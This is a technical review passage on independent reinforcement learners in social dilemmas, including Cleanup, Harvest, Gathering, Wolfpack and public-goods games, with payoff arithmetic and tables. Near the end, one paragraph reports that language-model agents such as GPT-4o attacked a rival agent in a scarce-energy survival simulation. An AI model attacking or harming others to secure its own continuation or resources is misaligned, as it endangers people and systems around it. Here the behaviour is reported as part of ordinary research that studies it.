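Non-stationarity is also a difficulty for agents with identical interests, which have no incentive to exploit each other. *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games* (Matignon et al., 2012) lists it as one of five causes of failed coordination in fully cooperative games.

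The Stag Hunt is a harder case, because cooperating is the better choice only if the partner cooperates more often than a threshold rate. Ganguly, Jonnalagadda and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Paranoia*, analyse a version in which the safe move always gives the same reward. They derive that a partner's random exploration exponentially erodes a learner's margin above this threshold, and argue that once cooperation falls below the threshold, the collapse is irreversible.

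In their formula, cooperation falls toward the threshold but doesn't cross it, so a random fluctuation has to push it across. The result still shows that changes in a partner's behaviour can destroy cooperation even when it was already an equilibrium of a single round. But a partner that becomes more cooperative can also make the learner more cooperative.

### The effect that the update leaves out

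The opponent-aware learner that Foerster and colleagues tested against naive learners maximises its return after the partner's next learning step. If the partner is a naive learner with step size η, that step is

Δθ₂ = η ∇₂V₂(θ₁, θ₂),

where ∇₂ is the gradient over the partner's parameters. As *Proximal Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) stresses, the method treats Δθ₂ as a function of θ₁, the agent's own parameters. For a small step, the agent's return afterwards is approximately

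V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂) ≈ V₁(θ₁, θ₂) + (Δθ₂)ᵀ ∇₂V₁(θ₁, θ₂).

Foerster and colleagues differentiate this over θ₁, treating ∇₂V₁ as constant, and obtain the update

θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ ∇₁V₁ + δη (∇₂V₁)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂V₂.

A naive learner uses only δ∇₁V₁. In the omitted term, ∇₂V₁ measures how much the agent gains when the partner's parameters change, and ∇₁∇₂V₂ measures how the agent's parameters alter the direction in which the partner learns. The formula above covers a single update. If θ₂′ is the partner's parameters after any number of updates, the omitted effect is (dθ₂′/dθ₁)ᵀ ∇₂V₁, with the gradient taken at θ₂′.

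This term is zero in a single round of the reference game. The partner's payoff is 1 + 3x₁ − x₂, so its gradient with respect to x₂ is −1 whatever the agent does. An agent that anticipates its partner's learning would still defect, because it cannot influence that learning.

Repeated play is different. In one example, two reactive agents play the donation game with b = 1 and c = 0.5, and each cooperates half the time whatever the other did, so p = q = 0.5. Differentiating Wolfe and Plotkin's gradients once more gives the following values.

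| Part of agent 1's update, before multiplying by δ | Effect on p₁ | Effect on q₁ |
|---|---|---|
| Naive gradient | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Omitted term | +0.5η | −0.5η |
| Sum at η = 1 | +0.25 | −0.75 |

The naive gradient makes the agent cooperate less whether its partner cooperated or defected. The omitted term pushes the agent toward tit-for-tat, with more cooperation after the partner cooperates and less after it defects. At this starting point, p₁ rises only if η exceeds 0.5, so a small correction isn't enough.

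*Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* (2020) reports a similar dependence on η in experiments on a prisoner's dilemma where agents can predict each other's responses. Naive learners ended in mutual defection, and so did opponent-aware learners when η was much smaller than their own step size.

Leaving the term out also reduces the agent's own return. Foerster and colleagues found that each player in the repeated prisoner's dilemma had an incentive to switch from the naive update to the extended one. But the extended update requires the partner's parameters, either known or estimated from its behaviour, and an assumption about how the partner learns, so an agent that uses it is no longer an independent learner.

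### Which guarantees survive

Independent learners have convergence guarantees in some classes of game, such as Markov potential games. In these games, when one agent alone changes its policy, a single function called the potential changes by exactly as much as that agent's return, so all the agents' gradients climb the same function. *Independent Learning in Performative Markov Potential Games* (2025) proves that the policies of several independent policy-gradient methods eventually converge in such games, even if the environment responds to the agents' policies. A limit on how long this takes is known only for a special class of these games.

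The single-round reference game is a potential game, with potential −x₁ − x₂. The potential is highest at mutual defection, so learners that are guaranteed to converge in this game will converge to defection. The repeated donation game is not a potential game for reactive agents, because a potential would require the two agents' payoffs to have equal mixed derivatives for every pair of parameters, one from each agent. At the random start above, the mixed derivative over p₁ and q₂ is −0.75 for agent 1's payoff and +0.75 for agent 2's. Agent 1 therefore has less reason to cooperate when agent 2 forgives more defections, but agent 2 has more reason to forgive when agent 1 rewards cooperation more.

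Two-player zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss, also have convergence guarantees. Some proofs use two timescales, so that one player or one set of estimates changes slowly enough for the other to treat it as almost fixed. Others change the learning rule to damp the cycles seen in matching pennies. Recent work aims for last-iterate convergence, in which the final policies approach an equilibrium, rather than only the average of the policies over training. *Last-Iterate Convergence of Policy Dynamics in Zero-Sum Networked Separable Markov Games* (2026) extends such results to certain networks of players, and cites recent lower bounds as evidence that fast convergence depends on the structure of the game and the learning rule. Social dilemmas are not zero-sum. In the reference game, the payoffs add up to 6 under mutual cooperation and 2 under mutual defection.

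In *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games*, Yorulmaz, Aydın and Başar (2026) give a convergence guarantee for general Markov games. The players use a specially designed algorithm and share no information or source of randomness. Their play over the whole of training approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium, a mixture of joint policies from which no player would gain by committing in advance to a policy of its own. With H steps per episode, the error after T episodes shrinks in proportion to T^(−3/(3H + 1)). Cutting the error to a tenth takes about 22 times as many episodes when H = 1, and about 20 billion times as many when H = 10.

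Discounting improves this because distant steps matter less. But Yorulmaz and colleagues also show that, under a standard conjecture about the difficulty of computing equilibria, no polynomial-time algorithm can reach high accuracy in all such games.

This kind of equilibrium is also little help in predicting cooperation. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, mutual defection is the only coarse correlated equilibrium, because a player always does better by defecting than by following any mixture that includes cooperation. In the repeated game, when players put enough weight on future rewards, permanent defection and mutual grim trigger are both equilibria of this kind, so the guarantee doesn't determine which one the learners will reach.

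## Free-riding and delayed reward in Cleanup and Harvest

In a matrix game, players receive their payoffs as soon as they have moved. In Cleanup and Harvest, an agent that cooperates gives up apples now so that more will grow later, and any agent on the map can eat those. Hughes and colleagues identify two obstacles to cooperation in such games. The incentive problem is that a cooperating agent bears the full loss while the others take most of the benefit. The credit problem is that the benefit comes late and also depends on what the other agents did in the meantime, so the agent may never connect it with its own action.

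The incentive problem would remain even if an agent understood the game perfectly, and rewarding agents for the whole group's apples would not solve the credit problem. Either problem leads to a dirty river or a stripped orchard, so the failure of selfish agents doesn't by itself show which one is responsible.

### The rules of the two games

Cleanup has an orchard and a separate river. In Hughes and colleagues' version, five agents each earn a reward of 1 for every apple they eat. At each step, new waste appears in the river with probability 0.5, until waste covers 40% of it. Apples grow more slowly as waste builds up and stop growing above a certain level. Each episode starts just above that level, so no agent can eat until someone has cleaned. Agents clean with a beam that removes waste but earns no reward. As *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (2026) points out,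 an agent cannot harvest while it cleans, so it misses apples it could have eaten.

Later versions differ, so returns from different versions are not directly comparable. Guo and colleagues' version has seven agents and adds no pollution during the first 50 steps. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026), each use of the cleaning beam subtracts 1 from the agent's reward, so cleaning causes a direct loss rather than just a missed gain.

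Harvest requires no cleaning, but an empty spot can regrow its apple only if other apples remain nearby, and it regrows faster if there are more of them. Once the agents have eaten every apple in a patch, it stays bare until the episode ends, usually at step 1,000. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Leibo and colleagues, 2017) studied an early version called the "commons game". The table shows the probability per step that an empty spot regrows its apple, given the number of apples within a radius of 2.

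| Apples nearby | Perolat and colleagues | Hughes and colleagues | Guo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.005 |
| 3 or 4 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| 5 or more | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.025 |

Agents can also fire a beam at each other. In Hughes and colleagues' versions of both games, a hit lowers the shooter's score by 1 and the target's by 50. In Perolat and colleagues' game, a hit changes nobody's score but removes the target from play for 25 steps.

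### What an independent learner experiences

At the start of training in Cleanup, agents act more or less at random and almost nothing they do earns a reward. One tile of waste arrives every two steps on average, so the group has to clean faster than that to make progress. When apples appear, the agents already in the orchard eat them. Their updates strengthen whatever they did just before eating, which was moving around the orchard. An agent at the river gets nothing until it walks back and finds an apple nobody else has taken.

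Suppose an agent misses one apple while cleaning, and its work causes three extra apples to grow over the next hundred steps. If five agents share these equally, the cleaner receives 0.6 of an apple for the one it gave up, while the group gains a net two. A selfish agent that predicted this correctly would not clean. If every agent instead received the group's total as its reward, cleaning would raise the cleaner's reward by two. But the agent would still have to detect the effect of its cleaning from three extra apples, spread over a hundred steps in which the group may have eaten dozens of others.

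The learning algorithm adds to this difficulty. Hughes and colleagues used A3C, a policy-gradient method that evaluates an action by the rewards over a limited number of steps, plus a learned estimate of the value of the state that follows. An apple that grows after those steps affects the update only through this estimate. The estimate relies on the agent's view of 15 by 15 squares, which may not include the river when the agent is deep in the orchard.

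In Harvest, the agent earns rewards from the beginning and first learns to collect apples faster. Under Hughes and colleagues' regrowth rates, if an agent eats one apple from an isolated two-by-two block, three neighbours remain and the apple returns after about 20 steps on average. A lone agent that waits for it each time could collect around 50 apples from the block in one episode. If it eats all four at once, it gets only those four, and the block stays bare for the rest of the episode.

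The incentive problem arises when a second agent will eat whatever the first leaves. The first agent then gives up a reward of 3 by leaving three apples and saves nothing. The credit problem arises because there is no penalty for stripping the block. The last apple earns 1, just like the others, and the loss is the apples that don't grow back over hundreds of later steps. Even an agent that holds back will often see the block disappear, because another agent may eat the last apple.

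According to Hughes and colleagues, agents in Cleanup first learn behaviour that involves several cooperators, whereas agents in Harvest first learn to defect. This fits the games' starting conditions, since nobody in Cleanup can eat until somebody cleans, while Harvest begins with a full orchard and immediate rewards for picking.

### What the Schelling diagrams show

To produce their Schelling diagrams, Hughes and colleagues made cooperators in Harvest by preventing some agents from picking apples in sparse areas. In Cleanup, they disabled some agents' cleaning beams and gave the other agents a small group reward to encourage them to clean. The diagrams show that both games meet the definition of a social dilemma. In Cleanup, an agent earns more in the orchard than by cleaning if enough others clean, but no agent earns anything if nobody cleans.

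Guo and colleagues' diagrams, which compare agents trained on common reward with agents trained on individual reward, distinguish the two games more clearly. The Cleanup diagram shows greed, because once enough agents cooperate, another agent earns more by defecting. Apples grow only if at least three of the seven agents cooperate, so an agent that starts cleaning alone still earns nothing.

In Harvest, the motive to defect is instead fear: an agent prefers to defect if some of the others are defecting, but does better by cooperating if all of them cooperate. In the open version of the map, a single defector severely cuts the others' returns by taking the last apple in each patch. In a version with two walled rooms, more than one defector is needed to do this, because a lone defector that has emptied one room must find the entrance to the other before it can do more damage.

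These results make Harvest look more like a Stag Hunt than a prisoner's dilemma, with mutual restraint stable once agents reach it. But a Schelling diagram compares only the policies used to draw it. Guo and colleagues' defectors learned in groups that stripped the orchard, and a defector trained among restrained agents might exploit them more effectively. The diagrams also describe incentives to choose one whole policy over another, so they cannot show whether a learner would detect those incentives from its own rewards.

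### Experiments that isolate one obstacle

Escape Room has the same incentive to free-ride, but without the delayed reward. In the version used in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026), each of five agents chooses at every step to stay put, pull a lever or stand at a door. An agent that pulls the lever receives a penalty of 1. If at least three agents pull it in the same step, the door opens and everyone standing there receives a reward of 10. The group's highest possible total is 17, when three agents pull the lever and two leave. The penalty and the reward arrive in the same step, and episodes last at most five steps.

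Mohamed and colleagues trained independent agents on this game with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used policy-gradient method. The agents shared no weights or rewards, and they never learned to pull the lever. Better credit assignment would not give a selfish agent a reason to pull it, because the benefit goes only to others.

Hughes and colleagues found the same with A3C in an even simpler two-player game. One player could press a button that gave the other more apples without affecting its own supply. The selfish agents had no reason to press it and did not learn to.

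Perolat and colleagues ran the opposite test, keeping the delayed reward but removing the other players. They trained a single deep Q-network agent, with a discount factor of 0.99, on a small Harvest map where a player acting at random will sometimes eat every apple. The agent learned a sustainable policy close to the best possible one, so this kind of learner can discover that restraint earns more reward, even when that reward comes later. The test covers only part of the credit assignment problem, because a lone agent does not have to separate the effects of its own actions from those of others.

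### Individual reward against common reward

When all agents receive the group's total reward, an apple is worth the same to an agent no matter who eats it. Guo and colleagues compare individual reward with this common reward, which removes the incentive problem but keeps the other agents. The table shows the returns for groups of seven PPO agents in Cleanup and Harvest, the number of river tiles they cleaned, and the number of apples they left on the map.

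| Game | Measure | Individual reward | Common reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleanup | Return | 0 | 970 |
| | River tiles cleaned | 9.28 | 109.54 |
| Harvest, open map | Return | 67 | 420 |
| | Apples left | 0.91 | 23.68 |
| Harvest, rooms with one entrance | Return | 71 | 338 |
| | Apples left | 1.71 | 17.57 |
| Harvest, rooms with two entrances | Return | 69 | 342 |
| | Apples left | 1.42 | 17.75 |

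The main training curves for both reward schemes come from agents that share one set of network weights. Guo and colleagues also trained agents with separate weights under both schemes and report essentially identical convergence. They do not specify whether the figures in the table come from agents with shared or separate weights, but their default configuration for Cleanup shares weights.

The behavioural measures confirm that the low returns come from defection. Under individual reward, agents cleaned less than a tenth as many tiles as agents whose incentives favoured cooperation, and they left about one apple on the Harvest maps. The credit problem therefore did not prevent cooperation when the incentives favoured it.

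The comparison doesn't isolate incentives perfectly, though. Common reward also shortens the delay between cleaning and being rewarded, because a cleaner gets a signal as soon as any agent eats, whereas under individual reward it gets nothing until it reaches an apple itself. Part of the improvement in Cleanup may therefore come from easier learning. But common reward is also noisier, because it includes the apples of six other agents.

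Guo and colleagues' runs with partial sharing show how much this noise can lower the return. Each agent counted another agent's apple at some fraction of its own. The return in Cleanup was 1,260 at a fraction of 0.25, 1,780 at 0.5, 1,310 at 0.75, and 970 under full sharing. The standard deviations at 0.5 and 0.75 are large, 340 and 410, but even a fraction of 0.25 gave a higher return than full sharing.

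Guo and colleagues suggest two explanations. With a common reward, agents find it harder to tell which of their actions helped, and an agent can earn as much as the others while doing nothing. With the best partial sharing, agents cleaned about 107 tiles, almost the same number as under common reward, but their return was nearly twice as high, so the common-reward agents seem to have cleaned enough but harvested badly.

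The same study also tested value decomposition networks (VDN), which train agents for a team objective by treating the team's expected return as the sum of one estimate per agent. VDN agents have no selfish incentive to avoid the river, yet they cleaned only 13.71 tiles, not many more than the selfish PPO agents. Guo and colleagues attribute VDN's weakness in the harder games to this simple sum, which cannot represent complicated interactions between agents. A near-zero count of cleaned tiles is therefore not proof of free-riding, since agents trained for a team objective can produce one too.

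In open Harvest, partial sharing had no such advantage. The return was 70 when others' apples counted for a quarter, barely above the selfish result, then rose to 283, 393 and 420 under full sharing. The two versions with rooms also did best under full sharing. Incentives therefore seem to explain most of the failure in Harvest, whereas in Cleanup the credit problem still lowers returns after the incentives have improved. Part of the reason may be that, as Hughes and colleagues describe the games, Harvest requires agents to abstain and Cleanup requires them to actively provide something. An agent in Harvest can hold back wherever it is, but one in Cleanup has to discover that a trip to the river is worthwhile.

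In Guo and colleagues' experiments, common reward was often less than ideal but far better than individual reward. This qualifies the 2018 claim by Hughes and colleagues that simply optimising the group's reward is ineffective because some agents become lazy.

### The rise and fall of the return in Harvest

Perolat and colleagues trained groups of independent deep Q-networks on an open map for several thousand episodes, as each agent's exploration rate fell from 1 to 0.1. They describe three phases.

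1. **Naivety, up to about episode 900.** The agents began by wandering at random and eating whatever apples they came across. The orchard stayed healthy, and the collective return was close to the highest it would ever be. The agents found no use for the time-out beam and soon stopped firing it.
2. **Tragedy, from about episode 900 to 1,500.** The agents had become efficient pickers and left the apples no time to regrow. In a typical episode at the worst point, the orchard was bare by about step 500. The group then collected less than half as many apples as it had when acting at random.
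3. **Maturity, from about episode 1,500.** The agents learned to remove rivals with the beam, at first only when apples were scarce and later when they were plentiful too. The return recovered and eventually rose slightly above its original level.

In the tragedy phase, the agents destroyed the orchard because they had become better at picking apples, not because they had learned too little. A lone agent of the same type learned to harvest sustainably, so the presence of other agents must have made the difference.

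The recovery came from agents firing the beam at one another, not from restraint. An agent hit by the beam cannot eat for 25 steps, so frequent firing leaves fewer agents harvesting at any one time. When Perolat and colleagues disabled the beam, the agents' final policies were much less sustainable. *Gossip Agents* (2026) also attributes sustainability in this version of Harvest to agents excluding their competitors.

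In another experiment, Perolat and colleagues gave the beam to only one of twelve agents. That agent took over a small territory, drove the others out and harvested sustainably within it, while the others generally exhausted the rest of the map. Excluding the others changed the agent's incentives because it could expect to eat the apples it left to regrow. When all agents had the beam, maps that made exclusion easier produced more unequal returns.

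Perolat and colleagues also drew Schelling diagrams comparing agents that used the beam with agents that didn't. After 3,000 episodes, using the beam gave an agent a higher return however many others used it, so the equilibrium is for every agent to fire. Yet the group's average return was highest when seven agents didn't fire. Early in training, after 500 episodes, each additional agent that didn't fire lowered everyone's return. An agent that never fires isn't necessarily cooperative, because it may still strip every patch it reaches.

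Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, observed a similar rise and fall with only two agents. They used A2C, a method closely related to A3C, and a version of Harvest in which the beam imposes a fine. The selfish agents' collective return climbed quickly, peaked, then settled at a much lower level, about 0.49 per step. Hardly any apples were left by the end of an episode. Unlike the agents in Perolat and colleagues' game, this pair did not recover. A fine lowers a rival's score but does not directly reduce the number of agents picking apples.

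The decline also appeared when Wei and colleagues gave both agents the average of their rewards, although the final return was somewhat higher, at 0.58. With identical rewards, neither agent could gain at the other's expense, so the incentive problem cannot explain that decline. This suggests a larger role for the credit problem than Guo and colleagues' results do, but the evidence is weaker because Wei and colleagues ran their Harvest comparison with a single random seed.

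Experiments by Mohamed and colleagues give another reason not to attribute every poor result in Harvest to incentives. They trained groups of seven PPO agents and, as a control, rescaled each agent's own reward without using any information about the others. This control scored highest of all the learners they compared on Nash welfare, a geometric mean of the agents' returns that favours groups in which everyone earns something. Rescaling an agent's reward leaves it just as selfish, so the difference in score must come from how it learns.

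### Selfish baselines in Cleanup

Hughes and colleagues established the usual baseline for Cleanup and Harvest in 2018. Their five selfish A3C agents failed to reach a good outcome for the group in either game.

Newer experiments with PPO give much the same result in Cleanup. Mohamed and colleagues trained five agents with separate networks, and these agents rarely cleaned. They could see the whole map, so a restricted view cannot explain the failure. Their 5 million steps of training might have been too few. However, Guo and colleagues use 300 million steps for Cleanup by default, and their selfish agents still ended with a return of zero.

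Selfish agents sometimes learn to clean the river, however. Wei and colleagues trained pairs of A2C agents in Cleanup and classified an agent as a cleaner if it used the cleaning beam at least 50 times per episode. All ten selfish pairs ended with one cleaner and one free-rider. The same happened in another ten runs in which the cleaning beam worked only half the time. In a pair, the cleaner can expect to keep more of the benefit than it would in a larger group.

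| Reward in Wei and colleagues' Cleanup | Collective return per step | Share of steps the cleaner spent cleaning | Cleaner's approximate share of the apples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | 0.12 | 18% | 17% |
| Average of both agents | 0.18 | 28% | 3% |

The last column follows from Wei and colleagues' measure of equality. Under individual reward, the cleaner did all the work and got about a sixth of the apples. Averaging the rewards raised the collective return by half, and the cleaner worked more even though it ate almost nothing, because it now received half the value of every apple its partner ate. The partner still did no cleaning. Wei and colleagues consider this division of labour suboptimal, but one agent doing all the cleaning is not enough to identify free-riding, because two agents with exactly the same reward settled into the same roles.

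## Scarcity, network size and learned aggression in Gathering

In Gathering, an agent cooperates simply by not attacking its rival, whereas cooperating in Cleanup means doing unrewarded work and cooperating in Harvest means leaving apples uneaten. A picked apple in Gathering returns after a fixed time regardless of how many others remain, so the agents can't destroy the supply by picking too fast. Leibo and colleagues, who introduced the game in 2017, found that independent learners could become peaceful or aggressive, depending on how plentiful the apples were and how large the agents' networks were.

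### The game and the agents

An agent gets a reward of 1 for each apple it collects. Agents can also fire a beam straight ahead, and two hits remove the rival from the game for a set time. A hit changes neither agent's reward, so the only reason to fire is to collect apples without competition while the rival is gone.

Each agent trained its own deep Q-network, with two hidden layers of 32 units and one output for each of the eight actions. Training lasted 40 million steps, split into 40,000 episodes of 1,000 steps, while the exploration rate fell steadily from 1.0 to 0.1. At the start, both agents therefore chose actions at random, and each fired on about one step in eight.

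Leibo and colleagues measured aggression by the beam-use rate, the number of shots divided by the time both agents were in play. An agent has nobody to shoot at while its rival is out of play, so counting that time would make a successful attacker look less aggressive than it is.

### Why scarcity makes tagging pay

The experiment varied how long apples took to return and how long a tagged agent stayed out of the game. Agents learned highly aggressive policies when apples returned slowly and removals were long. They fired their beams less when apples were plentiful or removals were short. These differences appeared early in training and mostly persisted. When further training changed how often agents fired, it almost always increased the rate.

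To see why both times matter, suppose an agent can pick an apple every two steps when another is always within reach, and needs ten steps to line up and land two hits. On a scarce map, one apple appears every four steps. Two agents sharing the map each get one every eight steps, while an agent alone gets one every four.

| Apples | Removal time | Extra apples while the rival is away | Apples missed while aiming | Net gain |
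|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce | 25 steps | 3.1 | 1.3 | +1.9 |
| Scarce | 5 steps | 0.6 | 1.3 | −0.6 |
| Plentiful | 25 steps | 0 | 5 | −5 |

Removing the rival gains an agent nothing when apples are plentiful, because the agent's own speed limits how many it can collect. When apples are scarce, the rival's share is worth taking, and the agent gives up few apples by aiming at the rival. The two agents together still collect fewer apples, because leaving an apple unpicked delays its replacement.

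Tagging a rival brings a gain only after the rival has gone, so agents that gave more weight to future rewards defected more readily. But Leibo and colleagues report that none of the agents learned to defect when apples returned faster than a single agent could collect them.

That last result limits what the scarcity experiment can show about cooperation. An agent with no motive to attack is peaceful because of its environment, so its behavior isn't evidence that the learning rule produces cooperation when attacking would increase the agent's reward.

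### Estimating the payoffs

To test whether Gathering was a social dilemma, Leibo and colleagues treated whole trained policies as if they were single moves:

1. They took peaceful policies from agents trained with plentiful apples and short removals, and aggressive policies from agents trained with scarce apples and long removals.
2. They drew one policy of each type for each player and matched them against each other in full episodes.
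3. They entered the resulting rewards in the matching cells of a two-by-two matrix, and repeated the process with new draws until the averages settled. This gave estimates of R, S, T and P.
4. They did this separately for each combination of apple and removal times.

Most of the combinations that were social dilemmas were prisoner's dilemmas, though some combinations were not dilemmas. Greed came from the chance to remove the rival and take every apple. Fear came from the disadvantage of being peaceful against an aggressive agent, which makes S lower than P. Two aggressive agents tend to take turns tagging each other, so each gets some time alone with the apples, but a peaceful agent facing an aggressive one never does.

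The peaceful policies came from settings where agents had little reason to shoot, so they may also have had little practice at dodging. If so, the estimates exaggerate how badly a cooperator must do against a defector. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas*, avoided this by changing the rewards instead of the environment, so both types of policy could be learned on the same map. They added the rival's reward, multiplied by a weight between 0 and 1, to each agent's training reward. A weight of 0 produced the defecting policies and a weight of 1 the cooperative ones. Like Guo and colleagues, they count whatever selfish agents learn as defection.

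### Wolfpack

In Wolfpack, the second game in the 2017 study, two wolves chase a prey. When one wolf touches it, every wolf within a set radius receives a reward, which is larger if both are there. Cooperation therefore means hunting together. Leibo and colleagues measured defection as two minus the average number of wolves present at a capture, which is 0 if both wolves are always present and 1 if only one ever is.

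Wolves learned to hunt together more often when the group bonus was larger and when the radius was wider. Some found each other first and then went after the prey, while others found the prey and waited for their partner before catching it. The estimated payoffs included examples of the prisoner's dilemma, Chicken and the Stag Hunt, depending on the settings.

### Changing the network and the replay memory

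Leibo and colleagues then kept the games the same and changed the agents. Larger networks had opposite effects on defection in the two games, but a larger replay memory reduced it in both.

| Change to the agents | Gathering | Wolfpack |
|---|---|---|
| Larger network | More defection | Less defection |
| Larger replay memory | Less defection | Less defection |

*Understanding Agent Cooperation*, a company summary of the study by Leibo, Lanctot and colleagues (2017), reports that the larger network was more aggressive in Gathering at every level of scarcity.

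The study's explanation is that some behaviours are harder to carry out than others. An agent collecting apples peacefully needs to find them and can almost ignore its rival. Tagging the rival requires working out where the rival is and where it is going, facing the right way and hitting it twice. In Wolfpack, hunting cooperatively requires coordinating with a partner that a lone hunter can ignore. The harder behaviour, which is defection in Gathering but cooperation in Wolfpack, needs more network capacity.

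A payoff matrix cannot represent this difference. Both games contain prisoner's dilemmas, so a model that treats cooperation and defection as single moves would predict similar behaviour in both. Network capacity only makes a behaviour possible, and the agent still needs an incentive to learn it.

The explanation fits the results, but the beam-use rate alone can't confirm it because it measures shots rather than hits. A larger network might also estimate delayed rewards better, which would favour tagging even if its aim were no better. A direct test would be to make aiming easier while keeping the payoffs fixed, and check whether the gap between small and large networks shrinks.

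Agents with the same incentives behaved differently because their networks differed in size, so at least some of them were not responding optimally. This complicates the company summary's comparison of trained agents to *homo economicus*, the perfectly rational actor of economic models. The paper is more cautious, comparing deep Q-learning to habit learning in animals and limiting its claims to cooperation that arises from habit.

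The replay memory held 100,000 steps by default (about 100 episodes) and 1 million steps in the comparison. Leibo and colleagues suggest that the extra experience helps agents in Gathering dodge more than it helps them aim, so attacks bring less reward. In Wolfpack, it gives the wolves more chances to learn to hunt together. A larger memory also retains more of the other agent's outdated behaviour, but any harm from this was not enough to increase defection in these games.

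### When defection is the easy default

The repeated prisoner's dilemma resembles Wolfpack more than Gathering, because constant defection is simpler than any strategy that sustains cooperation between learners. According to *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (2017), when many policies are possible, constant mutual defection often has a larger basin of attraction than policies that maintain cooperation, so learning reaches it from more starting points.

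Even in Gathering, only basic cooperation is easy. Leibo and colleagues point out that two peaceful agents may still need to coordinate to avoid heading for the same apple. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* shows how many apples a group can lose by failing to coordinate. In its experiment, language models wrote programs for ten agents in a version of Gathering. A simple hand-written program that sent each agent to the nearest apple and never fired collected 1.29 apples per step for the group, while the best programs written by Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 4.59. When given measures such as equality as well as reward, the models wrote programs that divided the map into territories and never attacked. All ten agents ran the same program and the score was their average, so this experiment doesn't test whether selfish learners would respect such a division.

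Yasir, Howes and colleagues (2024) provide the clearest newer support for the difficulty argument in *Environment Complexity and Nash Equilibria in a Sequential Social Dilemma*. They trained pairs of independent PPO agents on a five-by-five grid with two plants and a stag. Two agents that reach the stag's square together earn 25 each, an agent that reaches it alone loses 1, and an agent that reaches a plant earns 2. The episode ends once both agents have received a reward.

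Yasir and colleagues kept these payoffs fixed in eight versions of the game and varied the starting positions and whether the stag approached the nearest agent or moved at random. The agents mostly hunted together in five versions, but in the other three they almost always settled for the plants, earning a combined 4 instead of 50.

The stag moved at random in all three versions that failed. When it approaches the agents, they can reach it together without much planning, but when it wanders, they have to time their arrival. One version with a wandering stag still led to joint hunting, so random movement alone did not prevent it.

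The difficulty of arriving together explains the failures to hunt together better than the payoffs do, because the payoffs would strongly favour hunting if it were a single move. An agent whose partner hunts with probability y would expect 26y − 1 from hunting and 2 from foraging, so hunting would be better whenever y exceeded about 0.12. Yasir and colleagues describe foraging as the risk-dominant equilibrium, the safer choice when the partner is unpredictable. By the standard test, however, hunting is risk-dominant here, because an agent that switches unilaterally loses 23 if both were hunting but only 3 if both were foraging.

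### Later citations and later evidence

The Gathering study found that whether agents learned to defect depended on the environment and the agents, but some later work cites it for a simpler result. *Safe Equilibrium Policy Optimization for Strategic Agent Policies* (Arumugam, Manku and Dhanda, 2026) cites it as showing that independent learners converge to defection even when mutual cooperation would leave them better off. Wang and colleagues describe the study more accurately, reporting that agents learned to cooperate more when resources were plentiful.

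There seems to be no direct replication of the scarcity experiment with modern algorithms. *Iterative Empirical Game Solving via Single Policy Best Response* (2021) uses the name "Gathering" for a different game, the commons game of Perolat and colleagues, which is an early version of Harvest. Tagging is easier in that game because the beam is five squares wide and removes a rival with one hit, and tagging can also help preserve the orchard. Results from the commons game therefore don't show whether the original Gathering findings hold.

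Newer studies of scarcity use different set-ups. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, trained independent PPO agents on a version of Harvest. Groups of two to four sustained the orchard, while groups of five to seven depleted it. Adding agents leaves fewer apples for each, but it also adds rivals, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of scarcity.

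*Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026) examines populations of AI agents that independently decide whether to try to use a shared resource with limited capacity. When the resource was scarce, reinforcement learning by individual agents made overload more likely. As in Gathering, the effect of learning depended on scarcity, although these agents competed for access rather than attacking each other.

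*Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025) gave agents a way to attack, but the agents were language models with no training in the game. Two agents started next to each other with little energy and no source of more. GPT-4o attacked in 83% of trials and two Gemini models in 50%, while five other models never attacked. When the prompt described the situation as a game, GPT-4o's rate fell to 17%, although energy was just as scarce. Attacking in this simulation takes a single action and no aiming, so the differences between models don't test the difficulty argument.

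There is even less evidence on network size. *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation* (2023) compared networks of 64 and 128 nodes and found that cooperation varied less between runs with the larger network. But the comparison was meant to choose a network for the main experiments, and it doesn't test whether extra capacity favours whichever behaviour is harder to carry out.

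## How the number of agents changes the outcome

Willis and colleagues' Harvest agents depleted the orchard only in the larger groups. Cooperation may be harder to learn in larger groups, but each agent's share of the benefit also shrinks as the group grows, and that alone could explain the result.

### The linear public-goods game

In this game, each of N agents has one unit, which it either keeps or contributes. The game multiplies each contribution by m and splits the result equally among all N agents, including the contributor. An agent gets back m/N from its own contribution, so contributing changes its payoff by m/N − 1 and the group's total payoff by m − 1.

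With m = 3, a contributor has a net gain of 0.5 in a group of two and a net loss of 0.4 in a group of five, while the group gains 2 in both cases. The same arithmetic applies to the earlier Cleanup example, in which an agent gives up one apple so that three more can grow. The table compares a fixed multiplier with a fixed benefit per agent.

| N | Contributor's net, m = 3 | Group's gain, m = 3 | Contributor's net, m/N = 0.6 | Group's gain, m/N = 0.6 |
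|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +0.5 | 2 | −0.4 | 0.2 |
| 5 | −0.4 | 2 | −0.4 | 2 |
| 10 | −0.7 | 2 | −0.4 | 5 |
| 100 | −0.97 | 2 | −0.4 | 59 |

The public goods game with N agents is a social dilemma only if the multiplier m lies between 1 and N, a condition that *Partner selections in public goods games with constant group size* (2009) also gives. In a single round, the derivative of an agent's expected payoff with respect to its probability of contributing is m/N − 1, whatever the others do. With m = 3, the same selfish learner will therefore learn to contribute when N = 2, where there is no dilemma, and to defect when N = 5.

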